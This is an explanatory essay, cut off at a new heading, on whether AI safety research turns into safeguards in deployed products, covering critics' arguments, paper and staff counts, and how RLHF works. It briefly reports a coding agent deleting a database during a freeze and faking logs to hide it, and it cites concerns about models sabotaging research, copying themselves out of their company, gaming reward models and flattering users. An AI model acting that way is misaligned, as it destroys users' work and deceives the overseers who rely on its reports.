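# Does AI safety research reach deployed products in proportion to its output?

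## The criticism and what its terms mean

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers work at AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and at non-profits, universities and government institutes. In recent years they have mainly studied large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They have published thousands of papers, along with tests, benchmarks and policy proposals. Critics, some of them close to the field, say few of these results have become safeguards in products that people use.

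A developer trains a large language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, then adjusts it with examples, human ratings and automated scoring until it follows instructions. After testing, the developer releases the model in its own app, through an interface that other companies can build on (an API), or as downloadable files. Whoever builds the product adds the instructions, data, tools and filters around the model.

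Safety work can enter at any of these points. Most of the critics are concerned with the last one, the finished product and its surroundings, and think researchers have put too much of their effort into the earlier ones.

### Who the critics are and what they build

The bluntest statement of the charge that safety research stays in the laboratory is a position paper, *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026). It argues that researchers treat safety as something to instil during training, and that this cannot be enough for agents, meaning AI systems that run code, send messages and change databases on a user's behalf. It calls for the software around the model to block dangerous actions before they happen, and to accept a task as finished only when there is checkable evidence, such as a test run, that the agent did it. One of its examples is a coding agent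 that deleted a database during a freeze on changes and then produced false logs to hide the deletion.

The authors searched the titles of 28,560 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and estimated that there were 8 to 12 times as many papers on training as on deployment. They also gathered 52 publicly reported incidents, from Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016 onwards, and judged that a working layer of protection around the model would have fully prevented 40 of them. They made these judgements themselves and after the fact, and it is much easier to name a filter that would have stopped a known accident than to run one that stops the next accident without blocking ordinary work. Three of the four authors belong to Vast Intelligence Lab, and it is unclear whether the lab sells the kind of tools they recommend.

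Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), of the Technical University of Munich, make a milder, academic version of the criticism in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. They call safety "an emergent property of the deployment stack", meaning the model together with its data sources, tools, interface, operators and institutions. A typical failure on their list is a human reviewer who must approve an AI system's recommendations but has neither the time nor the authority to reject them. They say they do not reject existing safety work, and they offer a framework without estimating how common such failures are. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, reached a similar view after a workshop on safety engineering. The center's *AI safety category error* (2026) presents his thesis that talk of "AI safety" treats the technology as a whole system when it is one component of a system,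 and his advice to start building safe systems instead of waiting for AI to be safe.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest data for this version of the charge. It examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers published by five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and found that company research increasingly concentrates on training and testing models before release. Only 4% of the company papers addressed high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine or finance. Strauss, Moure and colleagues work in the AI Disclosures Project, which wants companies to open data from deployed systems to outside researchers. The paper recommends this, so the group has a stake in the finding, though its interest is in access to data rather than in a product.

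Other critics blame institutions. Tania Lea Aizenman Sanchez, founder and chief executive of the company Alygn, writes that nobody has built anything to connect safety research with the deployment decisions of thousands of ordinary organisations. She says that logistics firms, law practices and municipalities use AI agents without planning for incidents or assessing their suppliers, and that anyone harmed must go to court, where cases take years and judges lack the technical knowledge. She sees no existing body that could step in, because AI companies cannot credibly certify themselves, their customers lack the expertise, and regulators move more slowly than the practices they regulate. She compares this to finance, where banks set up clearinghouses because no single bank could credibly clear its own trades.

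Alygn, her company, is building what she says is missing: readiness assessments for organisations that use AI, an arbitration service, and a neutral forum for rival laboratories. Her claim that nobody has done this is therefore also an argument for her company, and she doesn't count the organisations that lack such arrangements. Better-placed sources confirm part of her complaint. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, includes among its priorities studying why organisations apply safeguards insufficiently or not at all. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, describes the same gap between research and practice from the operators' side. Researchers often assume that they can inspect the model and its data, while operators depend on systems that a vendor controls, and principles such as "human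 oversight" often never become procedures that staff can carry out.

Another criticism, from a security practitioner at a software company, is that safety specialists are concentrated at AI developers, while the banks, hospitals and software firms that use the models have few. The practitioner draws a comparison with older industries. Cloud providers secure their own infrastructure but leave customers responsible for what they run on it, and since 2011 US bank supervisors have expected banks to manage the risk of every model they use, including those they buy. In both cases, the harm depends on how the customer uses the product, which the supplier cannot see. The practitioner makes one large exception, for models that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack infrastructure, because customers could not replicate the developer's refusals and tests. The proposed remedy is more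 safety jobs in ordinary companies, which people with the practitioner's background would be well placed to fill.

Ng and colleagues want different research, Alygn wants a new intermediary, and the security practitioner wants the same people to work somewhere else. A reader could accept one of these complaints and reject the others.

### The argument in four premises

No critic sets out the whole case in order. Put together, it needs four premises:

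1. The research output of the AI safety community is large and growing.
2. Few runtime safeguards (filters, monitors, permission prompts and the like) come from that output.
3. Neither the normal delay between research and use nor the community's other kinds of safety work explains the shortage.
4. The community could have done otherwise.

The size of the output is the easiest of these to check, but it matters little to the dispute. The claim about runtime safeguards needs more care because it concerns where safeguards come from, not how many there are. Ng and colleagues themselves describe moderation services, permission systems and sandboxes as normal equipment in products on the market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, finds that developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with filters on inputs and outputs. A critic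 must therefore show that these mechanisms came from outside AI safety research, such as from product engineering or ordinary computer security, and counts of conference papers cannot show this. Ng and colleagues point out that several of the best-known tools, including Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails and Meta's Llama Guard, appeared mainly in technical reports, documentation and demonstration tracks. A search of conference titles misses these tools and so understates how much work on deployment exists.

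Most of the disagreement is about the claim concerning delay and other work. Critics rarely say how long a normal delay would be, and without a figure nobody can judge whether a result from 2025 is late. Practitioners answer that much of the community's work reaches users by routes other than a filter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives them some support. It finds that almost all state-of-the-art models use adversarial training (training a model on attacks so that it learns to withstand them), but that methods for reading a model's internal workings have seen little use in production. Because uptake differs so much between these two lines of research from the same community, an average would misrepresent both, which is a reason to track each line separately.

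Whether the community could have done otherwise depends on who is included in it. A university researcher cannot install a monitor in another organisation's chatbot. Strauss and colleagues stress that only companies hold the records of user conversations, safety incident reports and details of how they adjusted their models, so an outsider often cannot even test whether an idea would work on real traffic. Staff inside a developer have that access, but their employer decides what ships. Alygn's version of the criticism is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the community could have done otherwise. If no laboratory, customer or regulator could have closed the gap alone, researchers failed at something that was never within their power, and the complaint is really about coordination. Strauss and colleagues can make the assumption more easily, since companies could have opened their data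 and chose not to.

### What counts as research and what counts as a safeguard

The *AI safety research community* means the people and organisations whose stated aim is to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, whether they work in companies, non-profits, universities or government institutes. It includes a developer's safety team but not the developer as a whole. Its boundary with AI ethics is contentious. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) describes the two fields as largely parallel tracks, with safety focusing on very capable or deceptive systems and ethics on present harms and social bias. It puts the literature's tendency to stay within one track at 83.1%. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares the two literatures with a focus on harm to Black communities, found that safety papers use evidence from deployments, audits and human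 participants at a small fraction of the rate of ethics papers. The stated-aim definition mostly leaves ethics out, so it makes the community look more confined to the laboratory than a broader definition would.

*Research output* covers published papers, evaluations, benchmarks, reports and policy proposals. It excludes unpublished work inside a company, such as a monitor that a team builds but never writes about, even though such work may protect many users.

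Safeguards come in several kinds. A *runtime safeguard* is a mechanism that acts while a deployed system is in use: a filter, a monitor, a permission prompt, or a sandbox (a sealed-off environment where a program can do little damage). A *trained-in safeguard* is safer behaviour produced by training and shipped as part of the model. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the technical literature, makes the same distinction. Training lowers the base rate of unsafe behaviour but cannot anticipate every condition of use, and runtime mechanisms are meant to catch the unsafe behaviour that remains. A *release gate* is a rule or decision that delays, restricts or cancels a model's release on safety grounds.

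In the narrow sense, *deployed safety infrastructure* means runtime safeguards in live systems. The wide sense also includes release gates and safeguards trained into the model. *Transfer* occurs when a research result is built into a safeguard that operates in a deployed system.

The choice between the senses follows an older dispute over whether safety is a property of the model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI Snake Oil, published the essay "AI safety is not a model property". A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, grants them several points but rejects the blanket rule. It argues that some protections work best in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that it takes judgement to tell which. On that view, the narrow sense leaves out real protection. The wide sense includes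 too much. Nearly every commercial model has had some safety training, so if any amount counts, the criticism can be rejected without examining a single product.

Some dangers arise outside products. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that tests just before release come too late for some of them. A model that pursues goals nobody intended could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company while staff are still training it or using it internally. A monitor over a laboratory's own agents meets the narrow definition because the system is live, but it isn't part of any customer's product, so it should be counted under a separate heading.

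### Five test cases

If a chatbot declines to explain how to make a nerve agent because it learned to do so in training, the refusal is a trained-in safeguard and counts only in the wide sense. If a separate classifier, a model that sorts text into allowed and not allowed, stopped the request first, the refusal is a runtime safeguard and counts in both senses. The user sees much the same message either way. Strauss and colleagues note that the filters around a developer's own app may be absent when another company reaches the model through the API, whereas learned behaviour remains part of the model. But learned refusals are also fragile. Ng and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on about ten harmless examples weakened a model's safety training by more than 30%.

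A public benchmark, a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule, is research output, not infrastructure in either sense. It protects users only if somebody acts on the score, for instance by holding back a model that does badly. In that case the safeguard is the release gate rather than the benchmark. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks in universities and companies. They found a gap between what the tests are meant to do and how useful they are for judging deployed systems. Human raters often disagree about what is unsafe, and the developers had no settled way to tell whether a result holds outside the test. Five interviews are too few to show how widespread the problem is, but the finding is more credible because benchmark developers have good reason to think well of benchmarks.

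A system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, also counts as output. It can be good evidence that safeguards exist if it matches the system people are using. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit of public documentation from seven model developers and six hosting companies, tested whether an outsider could confirm that match. Doing so requires knowing which version the developer evaluated, which version is now in use, and which changes trigger a new evaluation. None of the 13 providers published all three. Some may keep complete records privately, so the finding covers only what the public can verify.

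Suppose a bank lets an AI agent read customer accounts but requires a clerk to approve every money transfer. This is a runtime safeguard in a live system, so it meets the narrow definition. But it may not involve any transfer of AI safety research into the product. The bank's security department probably took the idea from the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule decades older than chatbots, under which each program gets only the access it needs. The safeguard makes customers safer, but the AI safety research community can't take credit for it unless its work shaped the design. Any study that counts safeguards without tracing their origin will get cases like this wrong.

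A cancelled release counts only in the wide sense, because there is no live system for a runtime safeguard to act on, and only if the company cancelled it for safety reasons. Companies also drop models because they cost too much to run or lag behind a rival's, and outsiders usually have only the company's word for the reason. If safety was the real reason, the cancellation fully protects the public from that product, but it does not reduce the internal risks that METR describes.

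### What "proportionate" could mean

The claim that deployment is out of proportion to research requires comparing papers with safeguards, which have no common unit. One filter in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may matter more than a thousand papers. There are at least four ways to make the comparison, and they can lead to opposite conclusions.

The simplest measure is the share of output aimed at deployment. *Whose Safety?* reports that 0.8% of safety papers draw on deployed systems and 0.4% audit one. Ng and colleagues put mechanisms that act at deployment at about 5–8% of the papers they tagged as alignment work. Strauss and colleagues' 4% figure is for company papers on a list of high-stakes topics. The figures differ because the first study classifies papers by the source of their evidence, the second by the kind of mechanism they study, and the third by topic. The AI Disclosures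 Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers* (2025), the group's own summary of the third study, instead describes the 4% as the share of generative AI papers that address "real-world deployment impacts". None of these figures comes with an account of what the right share would be. They also leave out papers on training methods, even those whose methods every developer adopts.

A second measure is the transfer rate, the fraction of results published in a given year that are used in some product within a fixed time. In a hypothetical case where 400 results appeared in 2023 and six of them were used in products by the end of 2025, the two-year rate would be 1.5%. Whether 1.5% is poor depends on the rate in comparable fields, since most papers in any science lead to no product. The method also requires knowing which research each safeguard came from, which companies seldom publish,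 and it cannot yet be applied to the newest work.

One can instead measure the share of live use covered, meaning the proportion of conversations or agent actions that pass through a given safeguard. This measure gives more weight to products that are used more. If three products out of a hundred carry a filter and those three handle 90% of all conversations, the filter covers 3% of products and 90% of use, so critics and defenders could each quote a correct number. The share of use covered is unknown for much of the market. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how widely, or how well, companies that build on an API install the protections that developers recommend. Coverage also doesn't measure how well a safeguard works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, even as developers improve them.

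Harm prevented is the most important measure and the hardest to apply. It requires estimating the harm that would have occurred without a safeguard, then subtracting the safeguard's own downsides, including over-refusal (blocking harmless requests). The count of 40 preventable incidents out of 52 is the closest available measurement, but it is still far from measuring harm prevented. A list of reported failures omits attempts that existing safeguards stopped and failures that nobody reported, and it counts a rude chatbot the same as a stolen database. Prevention of catastrophes is even harder to measure, because a decade without an AI-assisted biological attack would be equally consistent with the safeguards having worked and with nobody capable having tried.

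## How much safety research is produced, by whom and on what

Computer scientists publish most of their peer-reviewed work at annual conferences, and the leading ones in machine learning are ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A count published in 2026 covers all 55,794 main-conference papers that these three accepted from 2019 onwards. Its compilers used a language model to sort the papers, by title and abstract, into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety.

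About nine in ten of those papers date from 2024 or later. The conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019, 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999, with NeurIPS still to come. The conferences grew more than fourfold over the period, but the safety share of accepted papers still rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The critics are right that the output is growing fast, though it is still a small part of machine learning research.

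*Whose Safety?* found a similar curve in a wider set of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, including meetings on language processing and on AI ethics. A language model first picked out 3,172 possible safety papers. A second reading dropped those that mentioned safety only in passing, leaving 2,182. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The two counts are weaker confirmation of each other than they seem, because they cover many of the same papers, use models from the same family (DeepSeek) and sort papers into almost the same categories.

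The totals depend mostly on how safety research is defined. Both counts use a narrow definition, limited roughly to understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems, and classify ordinary reliability separately. Roytburg's earlier *Mind the Gap!* used a broader definition that includes robustness, uncertainty and explanation. Of the papers that both studies classified, *Mind the Gap!* labelled 1,882 as safety, and *Whose Safety?* gave only 27.3% of those the same label.

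The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research-data project at Georgetown University, uses a broader definition. Its *How we define AI safety* covers research meant to make AI systems do their job "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". A paper on keeping a medical-image classifier accurate when a new hospital's scanners produce different pictures would qualify. On that definition, the Observatory lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one American author. It puts these at 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Because deployment is part of the definition, critics can't use that total as evidence that the field ignores deployment.

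### What the papers study

Under the narrow definition, most papers are about understanding, training or attacking models. The table shows how the 2,328 papers divide, with the matching numbers from *Whose Safety?* in the last column.

| Subject | What it covers | Papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | Share | Papers in *Whose Safety?*, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model | 657 | 28.2% | 761 |
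| Alignment training | Training a model to behave as intended | 457 | 19.6% | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | Withstanding inputs designed to mislead | 298 | 12.8% | 127 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 286 | 12.3% | 422 |
| Safeguards | Protections against harmful use, such as filters | 199 | 8.5% | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising work that people cannot easily check | 164 | 7.0% | 113 |
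| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing for abilities that could cause serious harm | 55 | 2.4% | 11 |
| Monitoring | Watching a model's behaviour or internal states | 53 | 2.3% | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks when several AI systems interact | 45 | 1.9% | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people about their aims | 34 | 1.5% | 14 |
| Agent foundations | Theory of goal-directed systems | 27 | 1.2% | 37 |
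| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions | 26 | 1.1% | 21 |
| Control | Limiting the damage a misaligned model could do | 9 | 0.4% | 2 |
| Strategy and forecasting | Predicting AI progress and planning for it | 8 | 0.3% | 6 |
| Model organisms | Models given a fault on purpose, for study | 5 | 0.2% | 3 |
| Biorisk | Help with biological weapons | 3 | 0.1% | 1 |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have morally relevant interests | 2 | 0.1% | 1 |

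The remaining 104 papers in *Whose Safety?* fall into two categories that the other count does not use: general tests for harmful output (91) and audits by outsiders (13).

Of the 2,328 papers, 252 (10.8%) fall under safeguards or monitoring, the headings closest to runtime safeguards. Adding alignment training, the main source of trained-in safeguards, brings the total to 709 (30.5%). The corresponding shares for *Whose Safety?* are 6.5% and 24.7%. So about one paper in ten or fifteen deals with the kind of mechanism that counts as deployed safety infrastructure in the narrow sense, and about a quarter or more do in the wide sense.

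These shares are less precise than the decimals suggest. Each paper gets one main subject, so a paper that uses a model's internal states to detect harmful requests might be counted under interpretability. Many papers on attacks also propose a defence. Adversarial robustness, left out of both sums, includes training methods that developers use. Conversely, a paper under safeguards may describe a mechanism that is too slow or too prone to over-refusal for any product.

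The mix of research topics has also changed. *Whose Safety?* reports that interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. The 2020 shares are based on only 34 papers, so the size of the change is uncertain. Its direction is consistent with the public release of chatbots, which gave researchers a product to attack, and the attacks were easy to publish.

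### How little of the evidence comes from products

*Whose Safety?* recorded the evidence behind each paper's findings. Among safety papers, 93.8% use automated scoring and 37.6% analyse a model's internals. Only 0.8% (about 17 papers) draw on deployed systems, and 0.4% (about 9) audit a system. Among ethics papers, 4.8% draw on deployed systems and 4.9% audit a system.

Part of that contrast comes from how the study classifies papers. *Whose Safety?* defines ethics research as the study of harms to people and groups, "usually in systems deployed or deployable today", and safety research as the study of highly capable systems and catastrophic risk. A paper about a live product that treats some customers unfairly therefore counts as ethics research, whatever its evidence. The study used a second model from another family to check some of its labels, including whether safety was a main aim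 of the paper and whether the abstract mentioned harm to people. Its agreement figures don't cover the labels for kinds of evidence, so the 0.8% is less well supported than most of the study's other numbers.

The 0.8% figure does not measure where research results end up. Suppose a company team invents a filter, tests it on a public collection of harmful prompts, publishes the result and installs the filter a month later. The paper would count as automated scoring with no evidence from deployment, even though the filter protects every user of the product.

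Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly from an open research database but also from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites. They used a keyword filter and then a language model to pick out the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The 4% figure for company papers comes from a separate keyword search for eight high-stakes areas, including copyright and factual accuracy. The same search produced a figure of 6% for university papers. Both figures are shares of all the generative AI papers.

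The calculation splits credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors. On that basis, the search matched 67 of 1,527 company papers and 217 of 3,578 university papers. Elsewhere the study gives weighted totals of 1,272 and 3,140, which would make the matched shares about 5% and 7%.

Among safety papers alone, the share is considerably higher, at about one in six. Strauss and colleagues report what fraction of the matches in each area also count as safety research, from 18% for finance to 94% for copyright. Applying those fractions to the matches gives roughly 110 of about 690 weighted safety papers. This estimate is rough because one paper can match several areas, but the 4% figure uses the wrong denominator for measuring safety researchers' priorities.

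The search terms are crude too. Those listed for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could miss a paper about patients or diagnoses. A match also shows only that a paper mentions a subject, so experiments on chatbot flattery count under behavioural risks even if they were done entirely in a laboratory.

Strauss and colleagues also found only four papers in their database on content moderation and filtering, which bear directly on runtime safeguards. That count is not directly comparable with the 199 safeguards papers at the three conferences, because the database covers only eleven institutions and stops in March 2025, before much of the recent growth. The database also leaves out system cards, where companies often describe the filters they run.

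### What conference counts leave out

Software can sort tens of thousands of papers by subject from their titles and abstracts, more than any team could read, but it can't judge whether a result is correct or find out whether anybody used it. Even the subject is sometimes doubtful. *Whose Safety?* compared two models, which agreed for 85% of papers on whether safety was a main aim or a side note. Safety was a main aim of most papers, though, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.46, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the authors reviewed all 131 disagreements on the main labels and chose the label from the study's model in 96. The review didn't cover papers on which the models agreed, so it missed any errors they shared.

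The larger omission is research outside the conferences' main programmes. The three-conference count excludes workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, and its compilers acknowledge that much safety research appears in those forms. *Whose Safety?* also excludes the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, which removes many evaluations. These exclusions help to explain some very low numbers in the table, such as nine papers on control and five on model organisms, which reflect where those researchers publish more than how much research they do.

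Two other lists cover some of the remaining research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* reviewed a year of alignment preprints, posts on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for researchers) and Twitter, and organised about 800 links. Its writers spent around two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the subjects. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 known papers, collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and used an AI model to select those clearly about safety. The resulting database has close to 4,000 papers.

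That method favours papers that resemble those on the starting list, and it misses work that other papers rarely cite. After a reader pointed to an interpretability team that publishes on its own website, the compiler found that two of its papers were missing. The compiler, a former quantitative trader new to the field, also thinks most of the papers have little substance and exist to further academic careers. This is an impression formed while building the database, not a measurement, but it is close to what the critics believe.

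Every count omits work that companies do not publish. Strauss and colleagues noticed a drop in published generative AI papers between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind, and cite reporting that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. A company that publishes fewer papers may be doing less safety work or keeping more of it private. Unpublished company work weakens the critics' second premise, because it means that some safeguards have a research history outsiders cannot see. The conference figures also leave out reports and forum posts, so the community's output is larger than those figures, which strengthens the critics' first premise.

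### Who writes the papers

The AI safety research community probably did not write most of the safety papers at the three conferences, which weakens the charge that it produces papers instead of safeguards. For that count, the full text of the safety papers was searched for a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and a language model checked whether each match was a real affiliation, an acknowledgement or just a mention. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a connection. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable full text did, or 16%. The tracked organisations published far more than before, but roughly 85% of the growth came from people without a visible link to them.

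The search missed about a tenth of affiliations, by the compilers' estimate, and correcting for this would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%. The composition of the list is a bigger problem. A university group that works on catastrophic risk but takes no money from a listed funder would be counted as an outsider, even though it belongs to the community as defined here. The 804 unconnected papers must include many from such groups, as well as papers by authors who moved into a fashionable subject and would not call themselves safety researchers. Nobody has separated these two kinds of paper.

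Among papers with a connection, the institutions that most often led the work were MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors (48 papers); Mila, a research institute in Montreal (46); and Google DeepMind (42). Mila's number is somewhat inflated because papers were credited to it on looser terms than to companies. The companies move ahead if one counts every paper with at least one author from an organisation, with 107 for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, is acknowledged in 120 papers, and the next most frequent philanthropic funder in 10.

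Companies also have influence out of proportion to the number of papers they publish. In the weighted figures from Strauss and colleagues, the six universities produced 438 safety and reliability papers and the five companies produced 255. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for this work than any of the universities. Citations are a poor measure of usefulness, but these show that much of the research other scientists build on comes from companies with products they could use it in. Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives shape what these companies study.

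### How many people work on safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the best-known estimate of the field's size, puts it at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (full-time jobs, or part-time work that adds up to them). About 600 are in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The author's estimate for 2022 was 400 in total. Part of the increase comes from a longer list of organisations, so the field may have grown less than these figures suggest.

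The numbers for each organisation are guesses based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. They include 50 technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 31 at METR, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. They exclude anyone who divides their time between safety and other research. One commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and another argued from the pattern of past corrections that the total might be too low by 50–100%. In another discussion of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a reader thought dozens of organisations were missing.

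This is the most recent count of the whole field, and it is probably out of date. According to an April 2026 review of hiring in the field, 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to complete research fellowships in that year alone. Most are at an early stage and not all will stay, but even a modest fraction would change the total. The estimate still supports the point about authorship. In 2025 the three conferences accepted 744 safety papers, most of them presumably with several authors, when by this estimate the field had about 600 technical researchers, many of whom publish elsewhere or not at all.

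Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, identified 373 people working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column carried by Mint in March 2026. That is a little over 3% of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000. The columnist commissioned the search after the companies declined to give staff numbers. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and defined safety work broadly enough to include security and the protection of users' mental health. It also considered people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, who are outsiders paid to report flaws.

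Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, three times the figure in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Glass.ai looked for anyone whose job seemed to involve safety, while the 2025 analysis looked for teams devoted to safety research. The six months between the estimates are too short to explain the gap, which suggests that much of a company's safety work happens outside its research teams.

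OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told the columnist that the estimate was too low, and again declined to give their own figures. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose daily work is reducing risks from advanced AI. OpenAI said it had large and growing teams, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI did not respond.

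The companies' reply is plausible, especially for runtime safeguards. An engineer who keeps a filter running under heavy traffic may have an ordinary software job title and never publish a paper, so neither a LinkedIn search nor a count of conference papers would find them. But a company can describe almost any job as partly about safety, and outsiders can't check the companies' claim to have many more safety staff unless the companies publish their staff records. Until then, the 3% is a rough outside estimate that probably misses some of the people who build safeguards.

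## Training models on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best counter-example to the claim that safety research stays in the laboratory. It trains a chatbot on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, did much of the work that made RLHF practical, and it became standard in commercial chatbots. The safeguards it trains into a model count as deployed safety infrastructure only in the wide sense of the term. The filters that companies run around a model are a separate line of work.

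### Learning from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more of it. This works well in a game that keeps score but badly for a task such as cleaning a table, because nobody can write a formula for a clean table, and a crude formula lets the system collect reward without doing the job. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed learning the reward from human feedback instead. They presented the method as a step towards addressing concerns that the objectives of AI systems may not match human values.

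Contractors watched pairs of one- or two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip in each pair. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices, and the system trained on its predictions. People needed to give feedback on only a small share of what the system did, less than 1%. About an hour of their time was enough to teach behaviours such as a backflip, for which it is unclear how to write a reward formula.

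OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3, a large language model that could continue a text but often ignored instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the result InstructGPT and trained it in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
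2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs to compare, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The reward model learned to predict which answer in each pair the contractor preferred.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts with no human involved. The reward model scored each answer, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

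The reward model gives every answer a score, and two scores together imply a probability that a person will prefer the first answer:

P(first preferred) = e^(first score) / (e^(first score) + e^(second score))

Suppose the first answer scores 1.2 and the second 0.2. The reward model then predicts a 73% chance that a person will choose the first answer, because e^1.2 is about 3.32, e^0.2 is about 1.22, and 3.32 divided by their sum, 4.54, is 0.73. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5.2 and 4.2 also give 73%, while equal scores give 50% and a gap of two points gives 88%. During training, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person chooses the first answer, the penalty is 0.31. If the person chooses the second, the penalty is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses them.

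The reward model only approximates what people want. A chatbot trained hard enough to maximize its score will find answers that the reward model overrates, and because people often like to hear that they are right, the chatbot can also learn to flatter. To limit the first problem, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty when the chatbot drifted from the starting model, which had learned from written answers. The penalty is a fixed weight times the natural logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become. For example, suppose an answer scores 1.2 and has become 20 times as likely. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so a weight of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.3 and reduces the answer's reward to 0.9.

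### What the training achieved

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training, and had contractors compare different models' answers. The contractors preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points. Giving GPT-3 a few worked examples in its prompt, to help it follow instructions, reduced this to 71%.

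The design has two weaknesses, and Ouyang and colleagues checked both. The judges came from the group of about 40 contractors whose preferences had shaped the model, so the model might have learned only their tastes. But contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The test prompts also came from users of early versions of InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the result barely changed with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. So the preference for InstructGPT is well established, at least for the mostly English requests of OpenAI's customers at the time.

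The gains in safety were smaller and less even. On tasks that required answers based only on the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but did no better on two tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, even if a user asked for something potentially harmful. They told contractors to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

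OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, in November 2022, a little over five years after the first paper. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. DeepMind used the same method to train its chatbot Sparrow, and Anthropic used it to train the predecessors of Claude. The five years between the first paper and ChatGPT are one measure of how long research normally takes to reach a product, which critics do not specify.

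### From human labels to written rules

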